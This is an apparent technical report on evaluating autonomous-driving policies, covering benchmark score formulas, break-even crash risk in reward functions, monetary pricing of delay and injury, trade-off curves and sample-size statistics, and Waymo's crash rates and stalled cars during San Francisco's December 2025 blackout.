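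The last two policies show the same problem. The policy retrained from scratch crashed least and got furthest, but it scored lower than the one that used the same warning signal and was only briefly retrained. Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions. Someone choosing a policy for its safety might well prefer the one retrained from scratch, despite its lower score.

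### How NAVSIM and nuPlan score a parked car

NAVSIM and nuPlan multiply the most important safety checks and average everything else. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give NAVSIM's original score, which works like this:

score = C × D × (5T + 5P + 2K) ÷ 12

- C is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, ½ after one with an object, and 1 otherwise.
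- D is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area, and 0 otherwise.
- T is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
- P is the car's progress as a share of the furthest that a rule-based planner could safely have gone.
- K is 1 if braking, acceleration and steering stay within limits for comfort, and 0 otherwise.

Because C and D multiply the rest, no amount of progress can make up for a crash. This is the main advantage over CARLA's formula. But a parked car that passes every check except progress gets 7 ÷ 12, or 58 out of 100. The table compares this score with CARLA's revised score, assuming nothing else goes wrong.

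| What the car does | NAVSIM | CARLA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 58 | 0 |
| Covers half the distance safely | 79 | 50 |
| Covers the whole distance with a near miss | 58 | 100 |
| Hits another vehicle halfway and stops | 0 | 29 |
| Hits another vehicle and covers the whole distance | 0 | 59 |

A car that never moves gets the same score as one that completes the drive after a near miss, because T and P have the same weight. But in CARLA, the car that never moves scores zero, lower than a car that crashes halfway.

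NAVSIM ignores progress in scenes where no car could safely have gone more than about 5 metres. A stationary car can get full marks in these scenes, which is sensible if it is waiting at a red light. In other scenes, its score of 58 points is an upper estimate, because many scenes begin with the car already moving, so it would have to brake first and might fail the comfort check.

Dauner and colleagues say that NAVSIM's score closely resembles nuPlan's, but the two score a car that stays parked differently. nuPlan has an additional multiplier that is zero if the car makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress, so a parked car normally scores zero. A car that makes just over a fifth of that progress can still get most of the points.

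The choice of scenes affects these scores as much as the weights do. Dauner and colleagues tested a program that drove straight ahead at a constant speed. It scored 78.7 on unfiltered scenes, compared with 90.9 for the human drivers. They then removed scenes where the program scored above 80 or the human scored below 80. On the filtered training set, the program scored 22.4 and the humans 94.9.

Neither NAVSIM nor CARLA has a category for delivery robots, so a researcher who adds them has to assign them to an existing one. In CARLA the choice makes little difference, because the penalty for hitting a vehicle is only slightly larger than the penalty for hitting a static object. In NAVSIM, hitting a robot would reduce the score to zero if the robot counted as a vehicle, but only halve it if the robot counted as a generic object.

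### How much crash risk a score allows

Like the left-turn reward of Leng and colleagues, any score that covers crashing, arriving and staying put has a break-even crash risk. Attempting a trip gives a better expected score than staying parked whenever the risk is below

(arriving − staying) ÷ (arriving − crashing)

where each word stands for the score of that outcome. NAVSIM's break-even risk is (100 − 58) ÷ (100 − 0), or about 42% per scene. A scene lasts four seconds, so a car at 36 km/h covers 40 metres. At the break-even point it would cause a collision roughly every 76 metres. For CARLA's revised score, with a crash halfway, the formula gives (100 − 0) ÷ (100 − 29), or about 140%. A result above 100% means that driving scores better even if the car is certain to crash.

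The break-even risk matters even though researchers use these benchmarks to compare policies, not to decide whether a car should be on the road. The history of early stopping shows that developers adapt their cars to a score, including its flaws. The problem is more serious for rewards, because training adapts the policy to them automatically.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to published reward functions, the rules that assign rewards in training. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

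Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total for the crash than for staying parked. One was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Another, from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, gave a point for every metre of progress, so on a one-kilometre trip the car got about 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and none for staying parked.

This means that a car that couldn't drive safely would still do better by driving than by not driving, although arriving earned far more than crashing.

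For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even risk. One was for crossing a junction where parked cars or buildings can block the view. The car lost 0.01 points at each step and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for arriving. Over a whole trip, this came to 0.8 points for arriving, −1 for staying put until time ran out and −10.1 for crashing halfway. The break-even risk is

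(0.8 + 1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) = 16.5%

or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car would be crashing once every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine functions required about one kilometre per collision.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with those of human drivers. They roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving was worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, which makes people look safer than they are, but that can't plausibly account for a factor of 2,000.

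Some newer reward functions and scores do better on the simpler test but still allow a lot of risk. If only the large terms count, the reward that Leng and colleagues used in 2025 makes staying parked better than crashing, but its break-even risk is 67%, four times as high as in the junction example above. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) gives exits and collisions equal weight, so its break-even risk is 50%. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) set a much stricter collision limit for overtaking, about one in 1,000 trips, but no method met it. These few examples can't show whether rewards have improved in general.

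A large collision penalty may teach a policy that still drives badly not to move, as happened with Bouton and colleagues' car, so there is a practical reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The final reward should reflect how bad a crash is, and researchers should report it separately from any temporary adjustments. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

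Knox and colleagues also question whether progress should count in proportion to distance, as it does in CARLA. A policy that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips but never starts the rest both have an average route completion of 50%. The researchers would rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway. Counting only arrivals avoids this problem, but it ignores the difference between being stranded one street from home and ten kilometres away.

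### Pricing delay and injury in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money so researchers can add crashes, delays and fuel without inventing weights. Governments already do this when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

That figure, called the *value of a statistical life*, comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

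If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, preventing one death is worth 580,000 hours, or about 66 years, of delay. A safety mechanism that adds 10 seconds to every trip costs about 5.6 cents per trip, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in 209 million trips. If a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, preventing one such injury in 21 million trips would also be enough.

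The same method gives a break-even risk for a junction. Suppose arriving is worth $15 to the passenger and an average collision costs $10,000 in injuries and repairs. Pulling out is then better than never crossing if the crash risk is below about 1 in 670. Waiting another 20 seconds for a safer gap costs 11 cents, so pulling out now is better than waiting only if it adds less than 1 in 90,000 to the risk. Both limits are far stricter than the 1 in 6 or 2 in 3 that some reward functions allow.

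There are several objections to these prices:

- **Small delays may not add up.** Ten seconds lost on each of 209 million trips comes to 580,000 hours, but most passengers wouldn't notice ten seconds. If such delays are worth less than their share of an hour, caution is even cheaper than the calculation suggests. The opposite may hold for someone who misses a train.
- **Willingness to pay depends on income.** People with less money pay less for safety because they have less to spend, not because their lives matter less. A single national figure avoids valuing their lives at less, but it then no longer reflects what each person would pay.
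- **The people who gain time may not be the ones at risk.** A passenger saves 20 seconds when the car pulls out early, while a pedestrian bears part of the danger and never agreed to the exchange. Adding up the money hides this.
- **Some outcomes have no obvious price.** Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger frightened by late braking, even though the car was never in danger. They also note that penalties for breaking the law can include fines, lost time and prison, which are hard to convert into one unit.
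- **Simulators rarely provide what the calculation needs.** Most studies report only a count of collisions, without the impact speeds.

Sometimes one policy ranks higher under any reasonable prices for collisions and delay. In the highway merging study by Li, Yuan and colleagues, the Lagrange multiplier cut the collision rate by 0.7 percentage points and added 0.49 seconds to the average merge. At $20 an hour, that delay costs about a quarter of a cent, so the slower policy is better if a collision costs more than 39 cents. The difference in collisions may be partly chance, however.

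Scoring policies in money can also show when neither is good enough. If each arrival is worth $15, each collision costs $1,000, and the cost of delays is negligible, the bold policy loses $6,650 over 100 trips and the timid one loses $2,550. The timid policy ranks first, mainly because it drives less, but leaving the car parked would cost nothing. With arrivals still worth $15, the bold policy is worth running only if a collision costs less than about $169, and the timid one only if it costs less than $150.

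## Choosing between frameworks: trade-off curves, limits and sample size

Researchers can compare safety frameworks without giving collisions a numerical weight. They can discard any policy that another policy beats on every metric, set a limit on collisions and compare the policies that meet it, or rank the metrics in order of importance. In each case, they need enough test episodes to tell a real difference from luck.

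### Trade-off curves

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *trade-off curve*, or Pareto frontier. Among the four frameworks that Song and Zhang tested, predictive correction dominates the proximity penalty and action masking. It doesn't dominate plain MAPPO, whose average delay was 1.7 seconds shorter. That average probably leaves out most of plain MAPPO's trips, but on the published figures plain MAPPO is on the curve despite its collision rate of 18.5%.

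Masking and the proximity penalty don't dominate each other. Masking had 3.4 seconds more delay per trip and 4.1 fewer collisions per 100 trips. If both rates are per trip, the cost of avoiding one collision is

(100 × 3.4) ÷ 4.1 ≈ 83 seconds of delay.

At $20 an hour, 83 seconds costs 46 cents, so masking is the better of the two unless a collision costs almost nothing. Masking also had the higher success rate.

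Comparing one version of each method can mislead, because most safety mechanisms have a setting for caution, such as the size of a penalty or the margin a mask keeps around other road users. Researchers can test each method at several settings and plot the results as a curve. The figures below are invented.

| Caution setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 s delay, 9% collisions | 11 s delay, 5% collisions |
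| Medium | 12 s delay, 6% collisions | 15 s delay, 3% collisions |
| High | 18 s delay, 4% collisions | 20 s delay, 2.5% collisions |

At the medium setting, A is quicker and B is safer, so neither dominates. But if B's results change steadily between settings, B would have a collision rate of about 4.5% at a delay of 12 seconds, compared with 6% for A. At a collision rate of 4%, B would have a delay of about 13 seconds, compared with 18 for A. B is therefore better across the range that both curves cover, although only A gets the delay down to 8 seconds.

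Bouton and colleagues drew curves like these for a left turn with one car and one pedestrian. They varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 points and the penalty for each time step between 0 and 0.05. Restricting the policy to actions verified as safe gave combinations of safety and speed that they couldn't reach by adjusting the reward alone. In *Learning to Trade Off Performance and Safety in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, Ding (2024) automated the process for fleets and produced curves for four scenarios that mix automated and human-driven cars.

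An apparent trade-off can also come from a flawed metric or a difference in speed. Earlier results on Bench2Drive suggested that models with better driving scores were less comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the benchmark's comfort score judged each second separately, so a stationary car was counted as comfortable for every second it stood still. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When they measured comfort per metre and compared models at the same driving speed, they could no longer detect the trade-off, though eight models are too few to rule out a modest one.

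The main weakness of a trade-off curve is that it doesn't pick a winner. It also rules out fewer policies as researchers add metrics. If each of k metrics favoured one of two policies at random, the chance that either policy dominated the other would be

2 × (½)ᵏ,

or 50% with two metrics and 12.5% with four. A researcher could keep a poor policy in contention by adding a metric on which it happens to do well.

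### Varying the scene instead of the policy

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) leaves each policy unchanged and varies the difficulty of the scene. In one CARLA test, the gap between two parked cars ranges from 3.64 metres to completely closed, and the tested car is 1.84 metres wide. At each width, the researchers estimate how often the policy tries to pass and how often it passes without contact. Ideally, a policy stops trying at about the width where it stops succeeding.

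The policies TFv6 and BridgeDrive had similar average driving scores in this test, 64.3 and 62.7. But when the corridor was too narrow, TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars in all 12. A total collision count would combine these crashes with crashes in corridors that the car should have been able to drive through.

Bulat and colleagues also calculate a "decision accuracy", which gives equal weight to clean passes through passable corridors and stops at blocked ones. A car that always stops scores 0.5. The measure requires clearly classifying each case as passable or blocked, which is easy for a corridor but harder for a gap in moving traffic.

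### A limit on collisions

Researchers can instead reject every policy above a chosen collision rate and compare success and delay among the rest. With a limit of 5%, only predictive correction passes in Song and Zhang's comparison. With a limit of 12%, masking and the proximity penalty pass too, but predictive correction still has the highest success rate and the shortest delay. With a limit of 4%, none of the frameworks passes, and it may be that none is good enough.

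A limit on the collision rate makes tiny differences around it decisive. With a limit of 5%, a policy that collides on 5.1% of trips and succeeds on 94% is rejected, while one that collides on 4.9% and succeeds on 60% is accepted. Below the limit, reducing collisions further does not improve a policy's ranking, so a policy with a 1% collision rate can rank below one with a 4.9% rate that is a second faster.

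Reporting the winner at several limits reduces this problem. A limit set by someone outside the study, such as a regulator, is also easier to defend, because the researchers can't choose one that suits their own method.

### A strict order of priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to choose between possible paths. Each rule measures how badly a path violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. If the order is complete, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, and then some paths can't be ranked against each other, as on a trade-off curve.

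The same method can rank policies. Song and Zhang's frameworks rank, from best to worst, as predictive correction, masking, the proximity penalty and plain MAPPO, whether the top priority is collisions, vehicle-robot collisions or success. If the top priority is delay, plain MAPPO ranks first and masking last.

Under a strict order, no gain on a lower priority can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. If collisions come first, a policy that collided on 4.7% of trips and succeeded on 10% would rank above predictive correction, which collides on 4.8% and succeeds on 81.6%. Measured collision rates rarely tie exactly, so success and delay would hardly ever affect the ranking.

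Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking cyclic, with policy A above B, B above C, and C above A. This can happen, for example, when collision rates within half a percentage point count as equal and delay breaks ties.

| Policy | Collisions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 14 s |
| B | 5.4% | 12 s |
| C | 5.8% | 10 s |

B beats A and C beats B on delay, but A beats C on collisions, so the ranking is circular. Fixed bands, such as 0% to 5% and 5% to 10%, avoid this, but a tiny difference can again decide the ranking when two policies fall on either side of a band's edge.

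A strict priority order can also lead to a harder crash. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s couldn't avoid hitting one of two vehicles that appeared about 12 metres ahead. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. There is a case for not swerving into a driver who has done nothing wrong, but this order would keep the car in its lane however much harder the resulting crash was.

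In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) checked a priority order against human judgements of paths in 92 driving scenarios. It agreed with people's preferences 80.9% of the time, which is close to the most that could be expected, since individual people typically agree with the overall preference about 84% of the time. But the test left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so it doesn't show whether people would always put safety before delay.

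The best order also depended on the situation. When several pedestrians came close to the car, the standard order ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Censi and colleagues themselves consider every priority below human safety open to debate.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

All three approaches can go wrong if the measured rates are far from the true ones. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For rates near 0% or 100%, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends methods such as the Wilson interval, because the usual approximation is unreliable there. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula:

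[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Five collisions in 100 episodes give an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%. Even 10 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

To compare two methods, researchers can estimate in advance how many episodes each one needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

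Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The factor of 7.85 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and gives an 80% chance, called the *power*, of detecting a real difference of this size. The table applies the formula to masking and predictive correction, assuming that the measured rates are the true ones and that each is a share of episodes.

| Metric | Masking | Predictive correction | Episodes per method |
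|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 61.5% | 81.6% | about 75 |
| All collisions | 7.1% | 4.8% | about 1,660 |
| Vehicle-robot collisions | 3.5% | 2.9% | about 13,500 |

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it. A test large enough to establish the gain in success could therefore be far too small to show whether the method protects robots.

Song and Zhang's ± figures probably include something besides sampling error from the test episodes, such as differences between training runs. If the figures were standard errors from the test episodes alone, predictive correction's success rate would imply about 310 episodes and its collision rate about 710, but both rates should come from the same episodes.

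For delay, the formula is

n = 7.85 × 2σ² ÷ d²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the delay on individual trips and d is the difference in average delay. If σ is 10 seconds, it takes about 100 completed trips per method to tell masking's 18.2 seconds from predictive correction's 14.2. Telling the proximity penalty's 14.8 seconds from 14.2 takes about 4,400. The evidence that predictive correction dominates the proximity penalty is therefore weakest on delay.

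A large test can still contain too few collisions. *MOVER* (2026) reports an open-loop comparison with 15,357 checks for collisions per model. One model had 29 collisions and another had 18, which is 38% fewer, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. As a rough rule, when two methods have equal exposure and collisions are rare, the difference between their counts should be at least

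2 × √(total collisions).

Here that is about 14, and the actual difference was 11.

Some published advice on sample size is too optimistic. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than 10 percentage points. But with 100 episodes per policy, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60% is only about 30%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 385 episodes per policy.

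### What zero collisions can prove

If a policy has a true collision rate of p, the chance of no collisions in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the collision rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Bouton and colleagues' policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, which puts the upper bound on its collision rate at about 0.03%. This is too high to confirm that the policy meets their limit of 0.01%. A policy that crashed twice as often as the limit allows would still have a 14% chance of completing 10,000 simulations without a collision. Confirming that the policy meets the limit would take about 30,000 simulations with no collisions, or about 47,000 with one.

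The calculation that identified the safe actions also provides evidence, but that evidence depends on how well the model predicts other road users. Running more simulations with the same model wouldn't test the accuracy of those predictions.

### Differences between training runs

Training involves random choices, so running the same training program twice produces two different policies. A number called the *seed* determines those choices. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a study of robot learning, therefore counts each independently trained policy as one observation, however many episodes it uses to test that policy. The standard error of a method's average collision rate is about

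√(σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × n)),

where S is the number of trained policies, σ is the standard deviation of their true collision rates, and n is the number of test episodes for each.

Suppose a training method produces policies whose collision rates average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between policies. Testing one policy on 1,660 episodes estimates that average with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Splitting the same 1,660 episodes evenly among five policies reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. A large test of one policy is fine for deciding whether to use that policy, but it provides little information about the training method.

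In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), each method has three training seeds and nine evaluations per trained policy. That makes 27 evaluations but still only three training runs. With so few, the uncertainty is large. Suppose a new method beats an old one by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points in three matched runs. The average gain is 3 points, but the 95% interval is

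3 ± 4.30 × 2 ÷ √3,

or from about −2 to 8. The 4.30 replaces the usual 1.96 because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. With ten runs, the same average and the same spread, the interval would be from about 1.6 to 4.4.

### Testing on identical scenarios

If every method faces the same scenarios, a few unusually hard ones can't make one method look worse than another. Suppose masking crashes in 71 of 1,000 scenarios and predictive correction in 48, including 30 where both crash. In another 41 only masking crashes, and in 18 only predictive correction does. *McNemar's test* uses just these last two numbers, b and c. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives the version for 25 or more such scenarios:

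χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The result is 22² ÷ 59, or 8.2. If the methods were equally safe, a value at least that high would occur about 0.4% of the time. Treating the same results as two unrelated samples would raise that figure to about 3%. With this much overlap, researchers would need about 875 scenarios to detect the difference with 80% power, instead of 1,660 for each method.

Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed traffic seed doesn't reproduce a CARLA run. Comparing policies on matched seeds can still be valid, but if the traffic develops differently each time, the policies will crash on the same seeds less often and matching will help less.

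Mistakes in matching can also create a false result. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an invented example with 40 pairs. Matching by starting position gives a 15-point difference in success with a p-value of 0.109, while matching by episode number gives a 40-point difference with a p-value of 0.00003. Re-pairing the same results can't change the overall difference, so the example makes sense only if the second comparison uses different results, perhaps because one policy got easier starting positions. Recording the starting position of every episode, as the paper advises, would reveal this.

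Repeating a scenario provides less evidence than adding a new one. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) has three repeats of each robot scene and estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of scenes, keeping all three repeats of each scene together. Driving researchers could do the same with repeated runs at one junction.

No two trips on real roads are identical. *RoboArena* (2025) handles this problem for robots by comparing two policies at a time across many scenes, without telling the evaluator which is which. In a road test, hiding the software version from the safety driver would also keep them from intervening sooner with the version they trust less.

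### Testing several metrics at once

Comparing predictive correction with three other frameworks on four metrics takes 12 tests. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The tests aren't independent, since vehicle-robot collisions are also collisions and every collision prevents a success, but the risk is still well above 5%.

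The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, each p-value has to be below 1.25%, and distinguishing a 7.1% collision rate from a 4.8% one takes about 2,350 episodes per method instead of 1,660. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) uses the less strict Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 4, the next with 5% ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With p-values of 0.1%, 1.5%, 2% and 4%, only the first passes under Bonferroni, but all four pass under Holm.

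A claim that one method dominates another needs no such correction if the method must pass a separate test on every metric. However, supporting the claim takes more episodes, because with 80% power on each of four independent tests, the chance of passing all four is only 41%.

### Adding episodes until the result is clear

The formulas above assume that researchers fix the number of episodes in advance. If they test after 100 episodes, find nothing significant and keep adding more until the p-value falls below 5%, each repeated test raises the chance of a false positive. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, offer a test that allows for repeated checks up to a chosen maximum. For two robot policies with success rates of 56% and 92%, the test was conclusive after about 20 trials each. With rates of 59% and 68%, it was still inconclusive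 after 100, and they estimate that a reliable decision would take about 500.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to scores that give partial credit. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program updates it:

X ← X × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The scores lie between 0 and 1, and ξ controls how much each result changes X. If ξ stays at 0.5, a clear win multiplies X by 1.5, a clear loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The researchers declare the new policy better once X reaches 20, which takes at least eight clear wins. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researchers check it.

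In one set of simulated robot tasks, partial credit reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to about 600, while the best test based only on success or failure needed 1,280. Comparing collision rates this way would still take many episodes, because collisions are rare and most pairs would tie.

### What a comparison should report

- The definition and denominator of each metric, including how the average delay treats unfinished trips.
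- The number of episodes, collisions, vehicle-robot collisions, arrivals and unfinished trips, as well as the percentages.
- Results at several caution settings, so readers can compare methods at equal delay or an equal collision rate.
- The number of independently trained policies and the results for each.
- A confidence interval for each difference between methods, and what any ± figure means.
- Whether the methods faced identical scenarios, and in how many only one of them crashed.
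- The main metric, any collision limit and the rule for ending the test, all chosen before it began.
- How much tuning each method received, and whether any of it used the test scenarios.

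## Crashes and blocked roads in robotaxi fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to estimate their crash rates fairly precisely. The public knows much less about how often the cars block a road, because Waymo claims confidentiality for the regular reports it files in California about stops.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

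Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same areas, on surface streets only. The rates below are vehicles in crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
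| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row works out to about 3 crashes, against 58 expected from average human drivers. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals for crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events. For three crashes, this gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, about 183 against an expected 1,024, the range is about 79% to 85%. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks cases without a report as unknown.

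Waymo doesn't give a separate rate for deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would result in 3.4 deaths, which is too few to measure a reduction precisely.

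The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and a sixth of the human benchmark's. This is consistent with other drivers running into cautious robotaxis, but the figures don't show which car was in front.

### How much depends on the benchmark

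Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. Several choices in this method affect the size of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends partly on how the comparison treats crashes that people never report. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those measures.

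The human benchmark also depends on location. Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which gives a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. Its reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90%, compared with 65%) mainly because the human benchmark is much higher there. Even against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco cars would have 73% fewer injury crashes.

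Robotaxis also drive many miles with no passenger. In California, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. If that share held for the whole fleet, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles driven with passengers. This is the fairer figure if a robotaxi trip replaces a trip in someone's own car, and it is still about a third of the human rate.

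The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Beating it shows that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but does not show that the cars match a sober, attentive person. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the higher standard of a "careful and competent" human driver.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate comes from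 64 crashes, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because crash data on automated cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers did have to use a lot of judgement. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 736 crashes from all companies, and they estimated that people would have reported only 22% of them. But misjudgements could explain the whole gap between Waymos and human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly excluded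 about 139 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they included.

IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but these counts don't show which company drove more safely. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to Enrico (2026) in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

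Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police data leave out untouched human-driven cars too. If a robotaxi stops in a lane and two other cars collide while steering around it, the crash doesn't count. The comparison also excludes close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises those that CNN investigated.

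### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

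*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that Waymo had declined to say publicly how many of its cars had stalled. Waymo disclosed figures three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the area affected by the blackout and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

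Even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the stops would add up to 53 hours. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion and some that had parked out of the way, so the stopped cars may not have blocked traffic for all of that time.

The city's records show what some of the stops did to other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes these cases:

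- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told companies to avoid the area.
- Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes.

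Dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

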